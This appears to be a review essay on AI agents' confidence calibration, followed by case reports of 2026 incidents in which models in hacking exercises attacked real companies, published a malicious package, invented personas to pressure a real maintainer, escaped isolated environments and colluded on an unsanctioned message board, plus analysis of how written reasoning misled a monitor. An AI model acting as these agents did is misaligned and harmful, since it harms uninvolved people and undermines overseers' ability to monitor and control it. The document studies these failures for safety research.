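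After training, the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by stated confidence had fallen to barely better than a coin toss. A user who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would have gained very little. But after similar training on programming problems, the ranking score improved on all three programming benchmarks, rising from 0.659 to 0.788 on one of them.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence. A model that always writes the same correct solution gets full reward, so training can push the probability of that text to 1. They state that every best policy must do this, but a model that alternates between two correct solutions scores just as well. Still, the reward does nothing to preserve variety. On the 2024 AIME, the model's average text probability rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, which shows that it had become very sure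 what to write but doesn't show how sure it was that its answers were right.

Their second argument is that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. Right answers usually come with higher confidence, so an update that makes them more likely also raises average confidence, but calibration requires average confidence to fall. However, the derivation of how confidence should change holds accuracy fixed, so it omits that rising accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. This is apparently what happened in the experiment.

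The same model took the tests before and after training, so this is evidence that training changed its confidence. However, it covers only one fairly small model and one training method, and the model was already badly overconfident before training. Ma and colleagues found calibration errors above 0.3 in every other model they checked on competition problems, so the extra round of RL can't be the only source of these errors. Their results also don't cover how often the model declined to answer, which the guessing arithmetic would affect most directly.

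### Forecasts of success at programming

Forecasting success is harder for an agent on a long task, because the outcome depends on dozens of steps it hasn't taken yet. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. A second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. The models were finished products trained with a combination of methods, so the results can show that they were overconfident but not why.

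In one condition, the second copy made its forecast before the work began, when it could read the task and the project's files but couldn't run or change anything. In another, it made forecasts from the record of the work so far, after the first copy had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. It also made forecasts after the work was done, either by judging whether the patch was correct or by looking for bugs before giving an estimate.

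The table shows how far the average forecast was above the success rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | 75% of the way through | After reviewing the patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks but predicted 77% after reviewing the patches. It had predicted 99% before starting, so its estimates could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

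Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. By the last check, Claude was too pessimistic, an exception to the paper's claim that all its results show overconfidence. The drops were little help in predicting which runs would fail, because confidence fell about as far in successful runs as in failed ones. Stopping a run whenever confidence dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

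Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers pick problems that current models find hard, and a forecaster used to ordinary software bugs would expect a higher success rate. If that were the whole explanation, lowering every forecast by a suitable amount would solve the problem. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

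But the supervisor cannot use such a correction to decide which patches to reject. The ranking scores after an ordinary review were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the three models, close to random guessing. They were slightly higher before the work began, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though the forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that a finished patch looks convincing. In a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecaster first put the chance of success at 45%, because the work depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in other software. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave that risk little weight and raised its estimate to 82%, but the risk remained and the patch failed.

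Asking reviewers to look for bugs counteracts this overconfidence in some cases. Another failed patch, to a library catalog, added a missing identifier to a list of fields. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while a reviewer told to look for problems gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

The request affected the models differently. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it reduced the model's confidence without helping it distinguish between them. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. A useful review should lower forecasts more on failures, as it did for these two models, though again the sample is too small to rule out chance. The more thorough review also costs more than twice as much, at $0.52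 per task instead of $0.23.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the models favored their own patches. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were also overconfident about the other's patches, so self-preference can't explain the main result.

### Confidence as the steps run out

A second copy that reads the record may judge differently from the agent doing the work. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 papers on the subject and ran experiments in which the working agent itself estimated its chance of success at every step. One task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. The other was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. The last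 two columns give the forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points:

| Agent and task | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the task, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts. Two of them were underconfident early on, so averaging over the whole run would have hidden much of this overconfidence.

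This can happen without the agents becoming more optimistic. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the late steps come mostly from runs that are going badly. Suppose 50 out of 100 runs succeed within 30 steps, and only 5 of the remaining 50 ever do. An agent that estimates a 55% chance of success throughout is calibrated at the start but 45 points overconfident at step 31. To stay calibrated, it would have to lower its estimate because the run is still going.

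This also helps to reconcile the late overconfidence with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed. They checked each run at fixed fractions of its length, so short and long runs counted equally at every point. Lin and colleagues measured progress in steps, as anyone supervising a live agent would have to, because the length of a run isn't known in advance.

On ALFWorld, a formula based only on the number of steps taken predicted success better than either agent's own forecasts did. Llama's forecasts had a ranking score of 0.293, so they tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, where runs are short, the step count was less informative, and Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the formula did.

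Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than the older Qwen model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 compared with 0.125). A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. The two models differ in size, developer and training, so this comparison can't show that RL caused the larger calibration error.

The ALFWorld agents also rated their confidence in each action, and they were underconfident throughout. Late in a run, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its next action's chance of success by 31 points while overestimating its chance of finishing the task by 42. A single number therefore can't describe this agent's confidence, even at one moment and by its own report.

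A model's accuracy at each step also isn't enough to predict whether it will complete the whole task. Multiplying Qwen's accuracy at each of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of completing them all without a mistake. The actual rate was 62%, because mistakes tended to cluster in the same runs.

The agents' first mistakes came early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Their average confidence in the mistaken action was around 85%, so their confidence was a poor warning sign. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. Only about one run in ten went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too many steps.

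### From doubt to action

Agents give all these forecasts in response to a question, but they may act on something else. A coding agent that gives its patch a 20% chance of success may still submit it, because an unsubmitted patch scores zero. The agent may also have evidence of problems that it leaves out of its forecast.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tried to predict agents' success from the probabilities the agents assigned to each piece of text they wrote. They summarized each run with 48 statistics, such as how these probabilities changed from step to step, and fitted a simple formula to them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the formula's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agents' stated confidence.

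That contrast overstates the formula's advantage, because the formula had learned from past results that agents usually fail this exam, and a low forecast for every question would already be fairly well calibrated. The ranking scores are a fairer comparison. The formula scored 0.644 on this exam, against 0.614 for stated confidence, and 0.706 against 0.593 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. So the record of a run contains some information about failure that the agent's stated confidence leaves out, but more on some tasks than on others. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent used any of this information in choosing what to do.

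Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, examined the link between doubt and action more directly. Matsnev tested five models on an online shop, ALFWorld and copies of 11 real websites. Matsnev also made versions of the shop and ALFWorld in which half the requests lacked a detail, such as the color of a shirt, and the agent could ask for it.

Each agent worked under three prompts. With the first, it stated its confidence after every action, but the program deleted the number from its history, so the number couldn't influence later steps. With the second, the number and the agent's explanation stayed in the history. With the third, the agent also rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if the rating was 0.5 or higher.

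The agents' stated confidence was higher than their success rate on every benchmark and with every prompt. Matsnev also found that a confidence score can appear to predict failure without containing any information. On ALFWorld, multiplying GPT-5.1's confidence across steps gave ranking scores of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave similar scores, 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs are longer and the combined score mostly reflected run length.

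Average task success fell slightly as the prompts asked for more, from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0%. This overall drop could be noise, because each average comes from roughly 2,500 runs and chance alone would move it by about 0.9 points. Matsnev thinks agents can do only a limited amount of reasoning and used too much of it on whether the request was complete. That is plausible, and GPT-5.1's success on the copied websites fell from 32.1% with the first prompt to 19.2% with the third. All three prompts asked for confidence, so comparing them can't show the effect of asking for it.

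The prompts had a much larger effect on whether agents asked questions. On the incomplete household tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification 4.5% of the time with the first prompt, 25% when it could see its earlier doubts, and 61% when it had to rate the request and act on the rating. It could evidently spot many of the gaps, but it rarely asked about them without instructions to look for them and act on what it found.

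Asking more questions didn't always mean better judgment. With the third prompt, Qwen3.5-35B asked about 51% of the incomplete shopping requests, up from 6%, but half of the requests it asked about were already complete, so its choices were about as good as chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10% of the incomplete shopping requests even with the third prompt. The rule for asking was automatic, so GPT-5.1 must have rated the other 90% as complete enough.

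## Case reports: test agents that took the real internet for an exercise

Matsnev's shopping agents could do no harm by failing to ask a question, because the shop was a copy. Between January and July 2026, four models from the AI company Anthropic gained access to real organizations' computers during hacking exercises that the company believed were just as sealed off. These were accidents rather than experiments, and they cover only seven runs. But each run left a record of the model's actions and written reasoning, so researchers could later restart a model from a chosen moment and change what it saw.

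### Exercises with an open door

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must break into a practice network and find a piece of information called the flag. Security specialists train on these exercises, and AI companies use them to measure how much a new model could help an attacker. The network and the company that supposedly owns it are normally fictional. The designer hides the flag in advance, and the player succeeds only by finding it.

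Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The practice machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the exercises measure what a model can do without them.

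In July, Anthropic found three incidents by searching 141,006 recorded runs. On September 9, it added a fourth, from a batch of runs the first search had missed, and published a much longer analysis of the other three. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. Opus and Mythos are both lines of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | How the model described the real systems | How the run ended |
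|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | The model made its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | Its budget ran out |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | A replica, until it recognized a real company | The model stopped |
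| Mythos 5 | Login details inside the exercise gave access to the internet | Simulated | Time ran out |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to the internet after its target had become unreachable or had resisted it for a long time. Builders of closed environments usually make sure a solution exists, but at least two of these exercises no longer had one.

### A real company with the right name

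Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional company without finding the flag when it came across the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, and later that the 433 accounts it had found belonged to real users. It still went on to download user records and delete an account. In all four runs, the model treated the same real company as its target.

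Anthropic paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model about its situation. 89% of the time, it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time, that it was authorized to access the system. Given three possible explanations, it assigned an average probability of 47% to a real company that had agreed to take part, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

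The researchers also used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded episode, often after editing what it saw. They added different pieces of information to the record and measured how often Opus 4.7 went on to act against the company:

| Information added | Any action against the company | Attempts to alter data, get around logins or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
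| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but the model hardly ever looked for it. Ownership or authorization came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. More evidence that the company was real had no effect because the model had already accepted that.

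When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized the attack and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission. The question may have given away the expected answer, but the model evidently knew enough about authorization to discuss it sensibly and didn't apply that knowledge while working. We would expect this if knowledge from outside the game survives training but the habit of checking doesn't. However, no comparison with an earlier stage of training shows that the model ever had that habit.

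### Eight attempts to give up

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognized that it could no longer complete the task and entered the command to give up, but a bug in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Between those attempts, the model explored, found an outside organization's machine, took control of it and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that they might belong to somebody else in about 1%. Anthropic has examined this run less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

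The model showed a kind of caution in this run, but it was useless because the exercise's way of declining the task was broken. Most games give an agent no way to decline a level at all. The model's caution was also rather narrow, because it noticed that the task was impossible but gave little thought to whose machines it was entering.

A working way to end the task might have prevented another of the incidents. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that began when it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

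### A replica of the entire internet

Unlike the other models, the internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real after its target machine shut down and its search led there. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) on the question. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, pointed to the real internet, but others looked odd, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

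The model then mistook nearby machines for other contestants' targets, tried to get into several of them, and succeeded with one. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 66% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the run, the model had judged 31% to be a sign of a real system and 38% a sign of simulation, and had called most of the rest ambiguous. It reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of the debate.

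The model had a good reason to start out believing in a simulation, because Anthropic had told it so. How much evidence should have changed its mind? By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds that the internet is real by

P(observation if real) ÷ P(observation if simulated)

Suppose the model began 99% sure it was in a simulation, which puts the odds of reality at 1 to 99. Suppose also that each sign of reality was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs were independent, four of them would multiply those odds by 256, making reality more likely than a simulation.

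This calculation can't rule out a perfect replica, which would also show genuine-looking certificates. The ratio is then 1, however realistic the details are. But someone would have had to build a copy of the entire internet for a hacking exercise, which is far less likely than a mistake in the network settings. The model still found the copy easier to imagine than a mistake by the people who set up the task.

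Late in the run, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped. Anthropic's July report emphasized this because the model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, was the only one to stop on its own. The replays made this look more like luck, because when the model was restarted from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

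It behaved much worse than its stated principles. When the researchers asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that a target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it still carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing its plan.

### Doubt at action 81

Mythos 5 correctly recognized that its practice network was fictional. At about its 30th action, it reached the real internet and assumed that this was fictional too. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so that the fictional company would install it.

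At action 81, the agent met protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It also reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then talked itself out of the idea that it was on the real internet. It didn't recognize the organizations that had issued the security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. A language model's training text ends some time before its release, so the correct date can look like the future.

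The model spent most of the remaining session trying to open the accounts it needed, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a person going to such lengths would probably have realized this was no longer an exercise. When 15 outside computers installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. They apparently belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of these companies leaked login details, which the model used to open the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

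### Replaying the run with different evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation, to test whether the model could recognize the signs it had dismissed. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

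These percentages exaggerate the bias somewhat. The separate copies had to answer the question, while the original model could skip it. They also saw each output without the preceding context, which included the false assurance that there was no internet access. But the option to skip the question explains little of the difference, because the original model chose "simulated" for about 98% of the actions where it took a position. The false assurance justifies that choice less after hundreds of signs to the contrary than it does early in the run.

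The model also became more certain during the run that nothing was real, even as evidence to the contrary accumulated. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

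Part of the drop came when the software replaced the long record with a summary, as agents commonly do to save space. After a second summary, acknowledgments rose back to about 40%. So the model's confidence depended partly on what a summary happened to preserve.

In another set of replays, the researchers made the internet look more real or more fake just before the model committed to publishing. With no change, the model noted in about 11% of replays that its target might be real. Evidence that the internet was real raised this to 88%, and evidence that it was simulated reduced it almost to zero. But the model took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time in all three conditions. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

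Mythos 5 went ahead as often right after writing that the target might be real as it did when it thought everything was fake. This is the strongest evidence in the case that it could notice a risk and act anyway, since a false belief can explain its actions only in the second situation.

A plain statement did work. When the researchers added a line saying that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. It was apparently willing to give up attacking a real target, but only once it had been told unambiguously that the target was real.

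Instructions about scope also worked, but they faded quickly. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task, then counted how often it stopped:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
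| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model keeps doing what it was doing. The editing may have added to the effect. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, so the edited record showed a model that had already ignored the reminder for up to three turns. A model that had really received the reminder at that point might have stopped at once.

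When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or limited its plans. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1% and 2% after the researchers challenged it without giving it new evidence.

Even the lower estimate would not justify the attack. If finding the flag is worth 1 point and attacking an uninvolved company loses 100, continuing at a 5% risk is worth 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4 points. The break-even risk is 1%. If the score counts only the flag, continuing is the better choice at any risk.

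Weaker evidence suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect what it had registered. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers called the question a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described its environment as simulated. These tools sometimes invent things, and Anthropic doesn't treat their results as decisive.

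The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic ran on the record to look for reckless behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only what it had done and seen, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments similarly became more confident after reading a tidy patch. A confident explanation can therefore make an agent's mistakes harder for others to catch and harder for the agent to correct.

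### The maintainer who was a "persona"

A separate incident makes it harder to blame all of this behavior on the false assurance. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

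In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. It called the maintainer a "persona", but the maintainer was a real person, who noticed the code and refused it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

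Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of this run, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued or prepared the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

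Five of the six other models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued when they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between what the models said and what they did depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

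Asking a model about harm makes it think about harm, so its answer doesn't show whether it had considered the risk while working. Unprompted, the models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Many of these runs therefore look more like a failure to consider the risk than a decision to go ahead despite it. Anthropic's replays are better evidence of acting despite a doubt, because there the model raised the possibility in its own reasoning.

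Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments in models' answers for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One, which appeared in 34% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so someone must have provided this way in. Another, which appeared in 26%, was that the other routes were blocked. Both arguments assume that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise, which is what they are supposed to prove.

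They would be quite good arguments in a closed environment, where an object that seems to lead to the solution is often there for that purpose. On the open internet, most things have nothing to do with the agent's task. But Mythos 5 could have picked up the assumption from reading about hacking contests as well as from training in closed environments.

All the bad arguments were for the conclusion that the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, with the model favoring conclusions that let it continue. The pattern is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so a bad argument that the maintainer was real would have been harder to spot.

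### The trap rebuilt in simulation

Replays start in the middle of a run, after earlier events have already led the model astray. To see how often models go astray on their own, Anthropic built a fictional exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. A language model simulated the surrounding internet. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

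| Model | Severely harmful action, Anthropic's test | Attempted delivery, UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 stands out in both tests, but the rates for the two newer models differ between the tests by a factor of thirty or more. Anthropic's measure is broader, since it includes creating a fake identity, and its simulator was set up to provoke bad behavior, so the absolute percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

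The results also don't show steady progress from older to newer models. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 caused severe harm in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, both lower rates than those of the newer models in the table. Differences in ability may explain some of this. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in UK AISI's test, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do.

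The models were right about being in a simulation, which is a more basic difficulty. In every harmful run in Anthropic's test, the model had concluded that at least part of the environment was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. A careful model might reach the same conclusion from an unconvincing simulation, but it would still not have permission to leave the exercise.

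Newer models may also recognize what the researchers are testing. Mythos 5's outputs mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves acceptably) in only 2% of UK AISI's runs. Such mentions were much more common with more recent Anthropic models. The newer models' better results could reflect greater caution or better detection of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which.

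Some models also tried to cross boundaries outside hacking exercises. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, tried in 70%.

### Incidents of other kinds

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was different, because the agents broke out of an environment that was actually isolated. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped through a previously unknown weakness and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned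 message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which would suggest that they had not mistaken the outside world for part of the game.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less dramatic cases, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Filling in a form is a routine step in tests that use copies of websites, where a made-up entry disappears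 at the next reset.

### One training episode in 4,000

Anthropic investigated whether training in simulations had taught the models to assume that they were always in one. It searched its training records for episodes in which a model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's RL episodes. In one episode, the model noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, then went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

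The episodes occurred mostly in certain tasks that involve operating websites and applications. Some of these tasks were faulty, so the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried things such as inventing data or guessing passwords. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of them.

In these episodes the model was right that the website was fake. Anthropic hypothesizes that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may lean toward assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This fits the theory well. If every website in training is a copy, an agent that checks whether a site is real earns no more reward than one that assumes it isn't, just as an agent that ran to the right in CoinRun earned as much as one that looked for the coin.

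The training records only modestly support this idea. Within the groups of tasks where the excuse mostly occurred, its frequency fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late, though it should have risen if reward were teaching it directly. Opus 5 had a higher late figure, 0.21%, yet behaved much better in the simulated exercise. But the search could find only excuses that a model wrote down while doing something wrong. It would have missed a model that silently assumed nothing was real during a training task that went well.

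Anthropic found no single root cause, and its other experiments suggest additional influences. Extra training tasks that reward good conduct reduced biased reasoning, and a model deliberately trained on flawed tasks carried out simulated attacks that the ordinary models did not. None of these experiments tested the hypothesis directly, because none varied the share of real and simulated environments.

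The false assurance remains a competing explanation for how the mistakes began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. If the network settings are wrong, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives a model that trusts it reason to conclude that whatever it reaches is fake.

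Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In July, it described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model) and said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. By the end of August, it was blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the setup. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. The early explanation had relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, which the replays showed was a poor guide to their beliefs.

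Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the models, which also used its own models to classify many of the results. UK AISI's replays support the main findings about Mythos 5. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter METR review that relies solely on a company report from August.

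The hypothesis about simulation also fails to explain half of the incidents. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, and Opus 4.7 said outright that its target was real. Like the other two models, both assumed that whatever they could reach belonged to the exercise. That assumption holds for nearly everything in a closed environment, whether or not the agent knows it is in one.

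## Observations of agents in open-ended work

In most of those incidents, the agents were supposed to stay inside a closed exercise. Other agents are deliberately put to work in open settings, where they steer balloons, run a shop, write software or do research. Many of them do the job well, and their mistakes are usually less alarming. But few of these trials include a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much training in closed environments contributes to the mistakes.

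### Balloons and a racing drone

Alphabet's Loon project provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, often without having measured that wind. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how a policy trained in simulation replaced procedures that engineers had written by hand. The simulator generated varied winds from past weather records and random noise.

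According to Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons*, Loon flew two balloons over Peru in July 2019, and the one with the new controller stayed closer to its target and used less power than the one without it. Loon then tested the controller on a group of balloons over the Pacific and later put it into regular service.

No controller, including the policy, could hold a balloon in place when every wind within reach blew the wrong way. Wind was the main source of surprise, and the designers had varied it in the simulator. A balloon that drifts away can also often catch another wind back, so many mistakes are recoverable. Loon's success therefore shows that a simulator can prepare a policy for the real world when its designers vary the right conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how a policy would handle hazards they left out.

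In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone called Swift in simulation. They recorded how the real drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added models of these differences to the simulator. Swift then raced human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich.

NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency, reports that Swift's best lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. The human pilots adapted better, however. Swift couldn't cope with conditions unlike those in its training, such as very bright light. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a human pilot can crash and fly on if the drone still works, while Swift had never trained to recover from a crash. In Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the roboticist Guido de Croon lists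 wind, less clearly marked gates and other drones among the remaining difficulties. Measurements from one hangar made the simulator more accurate for that hangar but didn't prepare Swift for changes in lighting.

### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages. These failures could have happened even if every possible event had been known in advance.

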